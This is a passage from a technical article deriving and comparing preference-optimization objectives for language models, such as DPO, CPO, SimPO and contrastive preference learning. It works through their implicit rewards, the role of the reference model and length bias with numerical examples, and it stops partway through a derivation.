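# Implicit rewards in reference-free preference optimization: SimPO, ORPO and related objectives

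## Preference pairs, KL regularization and DPO's implicit reward

Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected, to make answers like the preferred one more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, one of the most popular methods of this kind. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under the reference model (π_ref), a frozen copy from before that training. This score is called an implicit reward because it is computed from the language model's own probabilities, without a separate reward model. Reference-free objectives, including SimPO and ORPO (both 2024), drop the frozen copy and score an answer by the trained model's likelihood alone. DPO's derivation is a good starting point for understanding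 them because it shows what the reference model does.

### From tokens to preference pairs

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, conditional on everything before. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

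The product of several hundred token probabilities is inconveniently small, so researchers use the summed log-likelihood, log π(y|x), which is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. For example, an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18 and summed log-likelihood −1.71. Each additional token lowers the sum unless the model gives it probability 1, so long answers tend to have lower likelihoods than short ones.

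Supervised fine-tuning, the usual first step after pretraining, raises this quantity on a set of good answers. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that its gradient gives every token of every answer the same weight, so quality is judged only when the dataset is chosen. This limits how much a model can gain from imitation, because it also learns the flaws in the answers it copies. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, compared human reference translations with the output of a 13-billion-parameter translation model. For translations into English, one automatic evaluator rated the model's version above the human one 73% of the time. From English into other languages the figure was 42%, and the evaluator is itself a neural network, so the result is only suggestive.

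Comparisons are a way round this, and Rafailov and colleagues add that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. A preference pair is a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, where w and l stand for "win" and "lose". Human raters supplied the labels in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, whose 170,000 dialogues each end in a pair of answers. Models increasingly do the labelling. For most of their data, Xu and colleagues had two evaluation models score three translations of each sentence and kept the highest-scoring as y_w and the lowest as y_l, so a rejected answer in such data can be quite good.

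### The Bradley-Terry model

Raters disagree more often when two answers are close in quality. In a human study of summaries by Rafailov and colleagues, raters agreed with one another 65% of the time when they compared two strong systems and 87% of the time when one system was much weaker. A useful model of preferences therefore has to predict a probability that depends on the size of the gap in quality.

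The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, does this in the simplest way. It supposes that each answer has a reward r(x,y), a single number, and that

p(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If one answer has reward 2 and another has reward 1, the gap is 1, and the model predicts that the first answer wins σ(1) ≈ 73% of comparisons. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, since only the difference enters the formula.

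Fitting a reward model to real pairs means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the data. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward of the preferred response y_w is 1 higher than that of y_l, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

### The KL-regularized objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach that DPO set out to simplify, uses the fitted reward in a second stage. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The quantity to maximize is

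E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) ),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over answers that the model π itself generates. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part.

The penalty discourages the trained model from departing from the reference model. An answer that the trained model gives ten times as often as the reference model loses β · log 10, about 2.3β, from its reward, so the increase is worthwhile only if the answer's reward is better by more than that. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it saw in training, and a language model that moves away from such text can get high scores for poor answers. Second, the penalty preserves variety, whereas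 maximizing reward alone would make the model collapse onto a single top-scoring answer. A larger β keeps the model closer to π_ref.

Training with PPO requires holding four models in memory at once, by Wang and colleagues' count: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that PPO needs for its estimates. It also requires sampling new answers at every gradient step.

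### Deriving DPO

DPO rests on the fact that the KL-regularized objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues took over from earlier work in reinforcement learning. Fix a prompt. The objective is then the average, over the model's own answers, of r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of

log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β = log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)] ).

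The expression in square brackets is positive for every answer and would be a probability distribution if its values added up to one. They add up to

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β),

the partition function. Dividing the bracket by Z(x) gives a proper distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

and the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Nothing in Z(x) depends on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π* itself: the reference model, with each answer's probability scaled up or down by the exponential of its reward.

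A worked example with just three possible answers shows the effect.

| Answer | π_ref | Reward r | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.5 | log(π*/π_ref) at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 1.23 |

At β = 1 the best answer, C, is still less likely than B, because the reference model rarely gives it. Halving β makes C more likely than B. The last column, which matters most for DPO, contains the rewards 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z(x) = 0.77.

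In general, taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

So the reward is recoverable from the optimal model, if one knows Z(x). In practice nobody does. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^450 possible answers of a hundred tokens, and Z(x) sums over all of them. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both. It cancels. Writing π_θ for the model in training and putting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

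L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Computing the DPO loss on a pair takes four summed log-likelihoods, two from π_θ and two from π_ref, and no sampling. When training starts from π_ref, the implicit reward r̂(x,y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is zero for both responses, so the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each gradient step raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x), with a weight of β · σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)). Pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model can degenerate.

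The DPO loss compares how much each answer's log-likelihood has changed from its value under the reference model, so it can treat a pair as correctly ranked even when the trained model still favors the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a summed log-likelihood of −40 and the rejected one −30, and training moves these to −38 and −33. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, which rank the pair correctly, but the trained model is still about 150 times more likely to produce the rejected answer. DPO also has no separate KL penalty term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of π_ref.

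Minimizing this loss is guaranteed to solve the original problem only in an ideal case, where preferences follow Bradley-Terry, there is enough data and the model is flexible enough to reach π*. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO where they could measure the true reward, training GPT-2-large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment as scored by a classifier. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO reached higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence from the reference, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. This is decent support for the derivation, but the model was small and the task had an unusually clean reward.

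### The reward as something inferred

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers a reward that would make it optimal, reversing the usual task of finding behaviour that maximizes a given reward. The rearranged formula does this for language models, because given π_ref and β, any model π is the optimal solution for the reward β log(π/π_ref). Every model DPO passes through during its search therefore represents a reward function, and minimizing the loss selects the model whose reward best explains the judges' choices. DPO infers this reward from comparisons, whereas classical inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations.

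Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extended the idea to single tokens. They treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state, and show that DPO is then a "general inverse Q-learning algorithm". A Q-function gives the total future reward to expect after an action. According to the paper, a language model's raw scores for the next token are always the optimal Q-function for some reward, though this reward need not be smooth or well-behaved. Because even a bad model is optimal for some reward, the existence of an implicit reward is no evidence that it tracks quality. Any connection to quality comes from the preference data and from how well the fit generalizes.

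The 2023 DPO paper proves that adding a function f(x) of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal model. It also proves that β log(π/π_ref) can represent every reward function up to such a shift, provided π_ref gives every answer some probability, so DPO loses no generality by using this form. However, implicit rewards are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, because the missing β log Z(x) differs between prompts. An answer with implicit reward 2 to one question may well be worse than an answer with implicit reward 1 to another.

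The same reasoning works when an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) apply the same inversion to that objective and arrive at the core of SimPO.

### The reference-free methods, 2023–2024

The first two methods without a reference model were alternatives to PPO, not modifications of DPO, and one of them came out a month before DPO.

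- **RRHF** (April 2023). Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, rank several answers to a prompt by their average log-likelihood per token, penalize every wrongly ordered pair, and add a supervised term (the ordinary next-token loss) on the best answer.
- **SLiC-HF** (May 2023). Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, require the summed log-likelihood of the preferred answer to exceed that of the rejected one by a fixed margin, with a supervised term to keep the model near its starting point.
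- **CPO** (January 2024). Xu and colleagues put a uniform distribution where DPO has π_ref, so that the reference terms cancel, and add a supervised term on the preferred answer.
- **ORPO** (March 2024). Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, add a penalty based on the odds of the two answers to supervised fine-tuning itself, which merges two training stages into one.
- **SimPO** (May 2024). Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-likelihood as the reward and subtract a target margin inside the Bradley-Terry formula.

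A practical motive common to all five papers is to run fewer models during training. Yuan and colleagues say their method needs one or two models, compared with PPO's four, and Zhao and colleagues note that their supervised term serves the purpose of a KL penalty without a second copy of the weights. The objection to DPO is narrower because it concerns only the frozen model, which must also process both answers in every pair. Xu and colleagues say this doubles memory use and processing time. Meng and colleagues raise the same objection, and also object that DPO's reward doesn't match the likelihood that guides generation.

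In ordinary full fine-tuning, the reference model adds about a third to the computation, so an estimate of twice the computation looks too high. The reference model only runs forward, while the model in training also runs backward, and a backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes. The reference model needs memory for its weights but not for gradients or optimizer state. Because π_ref and the pairs stay fixed, one can compute the reference log-likelihoods once, store two numbers per pair and unload the model before training.

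## What is optimized when the reference model is removed

DPO's loss uses the two stored reference log-likelihoods only through their difference, so one number per pair is enough. Collecting the reference terms gives

L_DPO = −log σ( β[log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)] − m ), where m = β log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

The offset m is a constant for each pair. It is positive if the reference model gives the preferred answer the higher probability and negative if it favors the rejected one. Removing the reference model sets m to zero for every pair and leaves what I'll call the bare loss:

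L_bare = −log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) ).

For the pair from the previous section, with β = 0.1, the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers summed log-likelihoods of −40 and −30, so β times their difference is m = −1. The trained model gives −38 and −33, which raises this value to −0.5. DPO subtracts m and gets +0.5, so the pair counts as correctly ranked and the loss is 0.47. The bare loss is 0.97 because it uses −0.5 directly, which makes the pair count as wrongly ranked.

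The offset also changes how much weight each pair gets at the start of training. Under DPO, every pair starts with the same gradient weight, β/2. Under the bare loss, this pair starts with 0.73β, and swapping its two log-likelihoods would lower that to 0.27β. The bare loss therefore gives more weight to pairs whose rejected answer is more likely than the chosen one under the starting model.

Before preference training, a model often gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers scored by GPT-4. At that stage, the models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 43.5% and 43.9% of validation pairs. Length probably explains part of this, since a longer answer has a lower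 summed log-likelihood and GPT-4 tends to score longer answers higher. After DPO at β = 0.1, the first model's implicit reward ranked 72% of pairs correctly, but its probabilities still ranked only 49.5% correctly.

At β = 0.01 the second figure rose to 60.5%. Lowering β makes the model move further, which is different from removing the reference model. The loss still depends on β times the change in the log-likelihood gap since the start of training, and the starting gap is the same at any β. An implicit reward gap of 1 requires a change of 10 in the log-likelihood gap at β = 0.1 and a change of 100 at β = 0.01, which is enough to reverse most starting gaps.

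Çağatan and Akgün plotted the reference model's log-likelihood gap during DPO training of a 1-billion-parameter model. The gap stayed within a narrow range, and they suggest that in offline training the reference model may mainly supply a bounded margin, which SimPO replaces with a fixed one. However, they plotted batch averages, which would look steady even if the gap varied a lot from pair to pair.

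### The maximum-entropy derivation

The bare loss looks like DPO with a piece missing, but it has an exact derivation of its own from a different objective. Liu and colleagues gave the proof in an appendix, and Çağatan and Akgün, who credit them, used it to give SimPO a theoretical basis. The objective to maximize for each prompt is

E[ r(x,y) ] + α · H(π), where H(π) = E[ −log π(y|x) ].

H is the entropy of the model's answers. It is high if the model spreads its probability over many answers and zero if it always gives the same one. The temperature α sets how much weight the objective puts on entropy relative to reward.

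Both terms are averages over the model's own answers, so the objective is the average of r(x,y) − α log π(y|x). The same steps as in DPO's derivation turn this into minimizing KL(π ‖ π*), where the best possible model is

π*(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/α) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y exp(r(x,y)/α).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = α log π*(y|x) + α log Z(x).

In the Bradley-Terry model, the term α log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels, so y_w is preferred to y_l with probability σ(α log π*(y_w|x) − α log π*(y_l|x)). Replacing π* with π_θ and taking the negative logarithm gives the bare loss, with α in place of β.

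The solution differs from DPO's only in that π_ref no longer multiplies the exponential. The three-answer example from the previous section shows how much this matters.

| Answer | π_ref | Reward r | KL penalty, β = 1 | Entropy bonus, α = 1 | Entropy bonus, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

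With the entropy bonus at α = 1, C is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as A, regardless of the starting model's probabilities. With the KL penalty, C is only 1.2 times as likely, because the starting model produced A six times as often as C. Given unlimited comparisons among all three answers, both losses would recover the same reward differences but produce different models from them.

DPO's implicit reward can represent any reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, and this result also holds without a reference model. Liu and colleagues prove it for α log π, and Çağatan and Akgün also show that the representation is unique within each class of equivalent rewards.

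The derivation yields only the summed log-likelihood. Çağatan and Akgün call SimPO's averaging over tokens and its target margin "post-hoc empirical modifications" and say they don't follow from the maximum-entropy objective. Their claim that SimPO "is" maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is therefore true of its core, the summed log-likelihood, but the derivation can't be used to judge whether the two additions are right.

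### The uniform reference

Dropping π_ref from the loss does not leave the objective without an anchor. Suppose there are N possible answers and U is the uniform distribution, which gives each one probability 1/N. Then

KL(π ‖ U) = E[ log π(y|x) − log(1/N) ] = log N − H(π).

Since log N is a constant, maximizing reward plus α times entropy is the same as maximizing reward minus α times the KL divergence from U. So the reference-free objective still has a reference distribution, U, in which every possible string of tokens is equally likely.

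Nearly all of those strings are gibberish. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, log N for answers of exactly 100 tokens is about 1,037. A language model whose entropy averages 1 per token has H = 100 on such answers, so its KL divergence from uniform is about 937. For gibberish to be rare at the optimum, fluent text would need a reward advantage of roughly 937α to outweigh the number of nonsense strings.

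A model can't learn from preference pairs that fluent text is better than gibberish, because both answers in a pair are normally fluent. In DPO's solution, the reference model already makes gibberish improbable, so the reward only has to distinguish good answers from less good ones. With the bare loss, fluency comes from the initialization rather than the objective, because training starts from a fine-tuned model and usually stops before that fluency is lost.

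### Long strings outnumber short ones

A uniform distribution over answers is also strongly biased toward long answers. Suppose a language has two tokens and answers can be one, two or three tokens long. There are 2, 4 and 8 answers of these lengths, 14 in all. If every answer has the same reward, the maximum-entropy optimum gives each a probability of 1/14, so the three lengths have probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The longest answers get more than half the probability even though their reward is no higher. The optimal model stops (emits the end-of-sequence token) after one token with probability 1/7 and, if it continues, after two with probability 1/3.

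With a realistic vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and any maximum length above one, about 99.997% of permitted strings have the maximum length, so the bias is almost total.

If answers have no maximum length, no uniform distribution over them exists, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't sum to one. The partition function Z(x) is also infinite for a constant reward, and for any other reward with a lower bound. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a reward that falls steadily with length, Z(x) is finite only if the reward falls by more than α log 32,000, about 10.4α, per token. In DPO, Z(x) is an average under π_ref, which is a probability distribution, so it is finite for any reward with an upper bound. The published proofs for the reference-free case don't state a condition that keeps Z(x) finite, but they hold when answers have a maximum length, as they always do in practice.

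The reference terms cancel regardless of length because the distribution is uniform over whole answers, not over individual tokens. A model that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, including the end-of-sequence token, gives an answer of |y| tokens the probability 32,000^(−|y|). Using it as the reference model would give the offset m = −β(|y_w| − |y_l|) · log 32,000, so the reference terms would cancel only between answers of equal length. At β = 0.1, with a preferred answer ten tokens longer than the rejected one, the offset is −10.4, which is very large for a logistic loss.

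With a reward of α log π(y|x), an ordinary language model initially tends to score short answers higher, since each extra token lowers the sum. Training changes the model to make the scores fit the preferences. If judges preferred a long answer to a short one, the loss without a reference model stays high until the long answer as a whole is more probable than the short one. This takes a large increase in the long answer's token probabilities or a large decrease in the short answer's. DPO's loss, by contrast, falls as soon as the ratio of the long answer's probability to the short one's rises above its initial value.

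Liu and colleagues tested the bare loss by fine-tuning a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback with several objectives, trying a range of β for each. They scored the resulting models by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Objective | Best β | Win rate | Pairs ranked correctly by probability | Answer length relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 7.6 | 43.5% | 1.0 |
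| DPO | 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5% | 1.8 |
| Bare loss | 100 | 12.8 | 69.7% | 3.6 |
| DPO with a prompt-free reference | 0.01 | 13.6 | 60.2% | 1.9 |

The bare loss improved the model, but less than DPO did, and it made answers more than three times as long. Yet it produced the best ranking of existing answers by probability. Training a model to rank answers correctly evidently does not ensure that it writes good ones, which is a problem for the argument that a reward should match the likelihood used in generation.

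For the variant in the last row, Liu and colleagues scored an answer by how likely it makes the prompt, p(x|y). By Bayes' theorem, this is proportional to π_θ(y|x)/p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the answer without any prompt, which they computed with the starting model. The variant is therefore DPO with a reference model that never sees the prompt. It produced answers nearly as short as DPO's, which suggests that much of the reference model's effect on length comes from how probable the answer is without the prompt.

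I wouldn't attribute the whole length effect to the uniform reference. DPO also lengthened answers, especially at small β, where the end-of-sequence token lost more probability than any other common token. The bare loss gave that token even more extreme probabilities, but they separated preferred from rejected answers less well. A preference for length in the data would push both losses toward longer answers. The comparison also used only one base model.

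The best β for the bare loss is 100, ten thousand times DPO's 0.01. Liu and colleagues think that a stronger entropy bonus helps prevent degeneration. The shape of the loss may be a simpler explanation. The gradient weight on a pair is β · σ(−β · gap), where the gap is the preferred answer's summed log-likelihood minus the rejected answer's. With β = 100, this weight is practically zero once the gap reaches 0.2, so the pair has almost no further effect on training. With β = 0.01, the weight is still more than half its initial size at a gap of 100, so the pair continues to change the model.

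### Contrastive Preference Learning

The same loss had appeared earlier in work on robot control, in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023). That paper replaces the usual assumption that people judge two clips of behavior by comparing the total reward in each. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, and it doesn't reach the goal in either clip. Both totals are zero, yet a person would prefer the clip in which the robot moves towards the goal to the one in which it moves away.

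Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) therefore assumes that people compare regret, the amount by which the actions in a clip fall short of optimal behavior. For a single action a in state s, the negative of the regret is the optimal advantage,

A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s),

where Q* is the future return to expect after taking that action and V* is the return to expect from the state under optimal behavior. In the maximum-entropy setting the optimal policy satisfies π*(a|s) = exp(A*(s,a)/α), so that

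A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s).

No partition function is left over, because V* already contains it. Replacing each advantage with the policy's log-probability gives the CPL loss for a preferred clip (+) and a rejected one (−):

L_CPL = −log σ( α Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t⁺|s_t⁺) − α Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t⁻|s_t⁻) ).

The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later actions. If the actions are tokens and γ = 1, the two sums are the log-likelihoods of the two answers, and L_CPL is the bare loss.

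When judges compare complete answers to the same prompt, the reward and regret models predict the same preferences. The advantages of an answer's tokens sum to r(x,y) − V*(x), because the intermediate values cancel. V*(x) equals α log Z(x), the same constant as in the maximum-entropy derivation, and it cancels between the two answers. Hejna and colleagues show this for the one-step case and obtain DPO from it by adding a reference distribution. The two models' predictions can differ when clips end before the task is finished, as in the robot example, or start from different states, as with turns from two separate conversations. Hejna and colleagues suggested multi-turn dialogue as an application but knew of no suitable dataset. In their main experiments, CPL did better than a method with a separate reward model on most of six simulated robot-arm tasks. These results are good evidence that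 the loss can train a policy, but weak evidence about how well it works on text.

"Contrastive Preference Learning" proves that CPL finds the optimal policy given an unlimited number of comparisons. Its analysis of limited data is more useful for language models. Suppose there are three actions, the data compare only the first two, and each wins half the time. The loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities, so (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both minimize it. The policy can therefore put most of its probability on an action that nobody judged.

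If the first action wins every time, the loss keeps falling as the second action's probability approaches zero, and the implied reward difference grows without limit. This is the usual case for language models, because preference datasets often have just one label per pair. The maximum-entropy objective describes the model an ideal fit would reach, but the loss itself has no entropy term to keep the rejected answer's probability above zero. DPO has the same weakness, since its loss also depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities and the constant m.

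For this reason, Hejna and colleagues regularize the loss by multiplying the rejected clip's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. Raising both log-likelihoods by the same amount doesn't change the unregularized loss, but it lowers the loss when λ = 0.5, so the regularized loss favors policies that keep their probability on behavior that appears in the data. They also tried a variant that restores a reference distribution, learned by imitating the data, and it worked in many of their settings. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) presents CPL in this KL-regularized form.

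### CPO's uniform prior and supervised term

CPO is the bare loss plus a supervised term. Xu and colleagues don't derive the bare loss from maximum entropy. They justify putting the uniform distribution U in place of π_ref with a theorem that the bare loss is an upper bound, up to a constant C, on the DPO loss with an ideal reference model π_w, one that perfectly matches the preferred data:

L(π_θ; π_w) + C ≤ L(π_θ; U).

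The theorem's proof assumes that π_w gives the preferred answer probability 1, so any different answer has probability 0. This makes the proof's constant, C = E[β log π_w(y_l|x)], minus infinity, while the DPO loss with π_w as its reference is plus infinity. Their sum is undefined, so the proof does not establish the theorem.

One can repair the bound by allowing π_w to give other answers some probability, but the result is too general to be of much help. For every reference model with finite offsets,

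L_DPO ≤ L_bare + E[ max(m, 0) ].

This holds because subtracting a positive m inside the σ raises the loss on a pair by at most m, and subtracting a negative m lowers it. The bound therefore applies however good or bad the reference model is, so it can't show that a uniform prior approximates any particular one. Minimizing an upper bound also doesn't necessarily minimize the quantity it bounds. *InPars+* (2025), a paper on synthetic data for search systems, still describes CPO as an approximation of DPO that minimizes its upper bound. The maximum-entropy derivation is a much better justification for the same formula.

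The supervised term begins as a constraint that the trained model stay close to the preferred data, with KL(π_w ‖ π_θ) below a small threshold. Xu and colleagues turn the constraint into a penalty with weight 1 and again set π_w(y_w|x) = 1, which reduces the divergence to −log π_θ(y_w|x). The complete loss is

L_CPO = −log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) ) − log π_θ(y_w|x).

This term penalizes the model for satisfying a preference pair by lowering both answers' probabilities or by moving probability to unseen answers, both of which the bare loss allows. With this term, the optimum is also no longer that of the maximum-entropy objective.

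In the CPO loss as written, the supervised term has a much larger gradient than the preference term. Its derivative with respect to log π_θ(y_w|x) is always −1, while the preference term's derivative never exceeds β in magnitude. For the pair with log-probabilities of −38 (preferred) and −33 (rejected), and β = 0.1, the preference term's derivative is −0.06. CPO might therefore seem to be little more than supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers.

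The translation results suggest that the comparison with rejected translations mattered in CPO, despite its small share of the gradient. When Xu and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on the preferred translations alone, its average score for translation from English fell from 82.7 to 82.4 on KIWI-XXL, a neural evaluator. Training with CPO instead raised the score to 85.7.

KIWI-XXL had also helped choose the preferred translations, so some of that gain may reflect the metric's biases. COMET-22, a separate metric that compares the output with a human translation, rose only from 87.0 to 87.7. BLEU, which counts overlapping words, fell from 31.9 to 27.0. Xu and colleagues regard BLEU as outdated for strong translation models and point to flaws in the human translations.

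## Length normalization: the average log-likelihood as reward

SimPO changes the bare loss by dividing each answer's summed log-likelihood by the answer's length. Meng and colleagues define the reward as

r_SimPO(x,y) = (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x),

which is β times the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The loss on a pair is

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ),

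where γ, the target margin, is a positive constant. A three-token answer with a summed log-likelihood of −1.71 has an average of −0.57. If its token probabilities recurred over 300 tokens, the sum would be −171 and the average would still be −0.57.

### The case for averaging

Meng and colleagues had two motives besides avoiding the overhead of a reference model. One was to remove the length bias of summed log-probabilities. Suppose two answers have 200 and 300 tokens, each with a log-probability of −1.0. The sums are −200 and −300, so at β = 0.1 the bare loss gives the shorter answer a lead of 10. If the judge preferred the shorter answer, the loss is about 0.00005 and the pair has almost no effect on training. If the judge preferred the longer one, the loss is about 10, and Meng and colleagues argue that the model lowers it by inflating the probabilities of long sequences, which can make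 its text degenerate. With averages, both answers score −1.0, so neither has a lead.

The other motive, a weaker argument than the length bias, was to train on the quantity that guides generation. Average log-likelihood is a common score in multiple-choice tests and in beam search, which extends several candidate answers at once and keeps the best. But Meng and colleagues didn't use beam search. For AlpacaEval 2 they sampled each token from a sharpened version of the model's distribution, and for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions, they took the most probable token at every step. Neither procedure compares whole answers. Malladi (2024) points out in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* that even taking the most probable token every time doesn't produce the answer with the highest likelihood.

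### A reward per token

The maximum-entropy derivation gives no reason to divide by length. One can, however, work backwards from SimPO's reward to an objective that it does solve. Suppose training with γ = 0 succeeds completely, so that the implicit reward matches the judge's reward up to a shift b(x) that depends only on the prompt:

r(x,y) = (β/|y|) log π(y|x) + b(x).

Solving for the model gives

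π(y|x) = exp( |y| · (r(x,y) − b(x)) / β ).

The shift b cancels when the loss compares two answers to the same prompt, as in DPO. In DPO and the bare loss, the shift also scales every answer's probability by the same factor. With length normalization, however, the shift is multiplied by the answer's length, so each additional token changes the probability by a factor of e^(−b/β).

If answers have a maximum length, exactly one value of b makes the probabilities sum to one, because their sum falls steadily from infinity towards zero as b rises. Every reward function therefore corresponds to exactly one model, up to the shift, so SimPO's reward is as general in this sense as DPO's.

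This model maximizes

J(π) = ( E[ |y| · r(x,y) ] + β · H(π) ) / E[ |y| ].

To see why, fix b at the value that makes the probabilities sum to one and consider the quantity

E[ |y| · r(x,y) ] + β · H(π) − b · E[ |y| ].

This is a maximum-entropy objective with reward |y|(r − b) and temperature β. Its solution is proportional to exp(|y|(r − b)/β), which already sums to one, so the partition function Z is 1 and the maximum, β log Z, is 0. Every model therefore satisfies E[|y| · r] + β · H ≤ b · E[|y|], with equality only at the solution. Dividing by the average length, E[|y|], gives J(π) ≤ b.

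If r is the reward per token, then |y| · r is the total reward of an answer and J is the regularized reward per token. The shift b is the highest value J can reach, and lengthening answers is worthwhile only if each extra token adds more than b to the numerator of J. Malladi also interprets the normalized score as an average reward per token, and connects it with a branch of reinforcement learning that maximizes average instead of total reward, usually for tasks with no natural end.

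When β = 1 and the only two possible answers are one and two tokens long, equal rewards give them unequal probabilities. With q = e^(r−b), the probabilities are q and q², and q + q² = 1 gives 0.618 for the short answer and 0.382 for the long one. Both have an average log-likelihood of −0.481. With the summed log-likelihood, the maximum-entropy solution would give each answer a probability of one half. That split has slightly more entropy (0.693 compared with 0.665), but its average answer is longer (1.5 tokens compared with 1.38), so its entropy per token is lower.

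The same preference for short answers reverses the length bias of the uniform reference. In the language with two tokens and answers of one to three tokens, equal rewards under the bare loss gave lengths one, two and three probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Equal rewards under SimPO give them 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a maximum length of 100, half the probability goes to one-token answers and a quarter to two-token answers, whereas the uniform distribution put almost all of it on answers of the maximum length.

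A maximum length isn't necessary when all rewards are equal, because the probabilities of successive lengths are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to one. With other reward functions, there may be no valid b unless a maximum length is set.

Normalization doesn't solve the problem of gibberish, and fluency still comes from the starting model, as it does with the bare loss. For answers of 100 tokens, with fluent text at an entropy of 1 per token, fluent answers would need a reward advantage of about 9.4β to outweigh the much greater number of random strings. At β = 2 that is 19, a gap at which, under the Bradley-Terry model, the random string would be preferred in only about one in 200 million comparisons.

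When rewards differ, as they do in practice, the length in the exponent has a much larger effect. If a judge prefers one answer to another of the same length 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1, and the optimal model makes the preferred answer e^(|y|/β) times as likely. With β = 2, that ratio is e^10 for 20-token answers and e^100 for 200-token answers. The same strength of preference leaves some variety among short answers but practically none among long ones. Çağatan and Akgün describe the same effect when they say that normalization scales the temperature with answer length.

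For their online experiments, Çağatan and Akgün normalize differently. They maximize the average of r(x,y) − (β/|y|) log π(y|x), so that each answer brings its own normalized entropy bonus. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r(x,y) = (β/|y|) log π(y|x) + β/|y| + λ(x),

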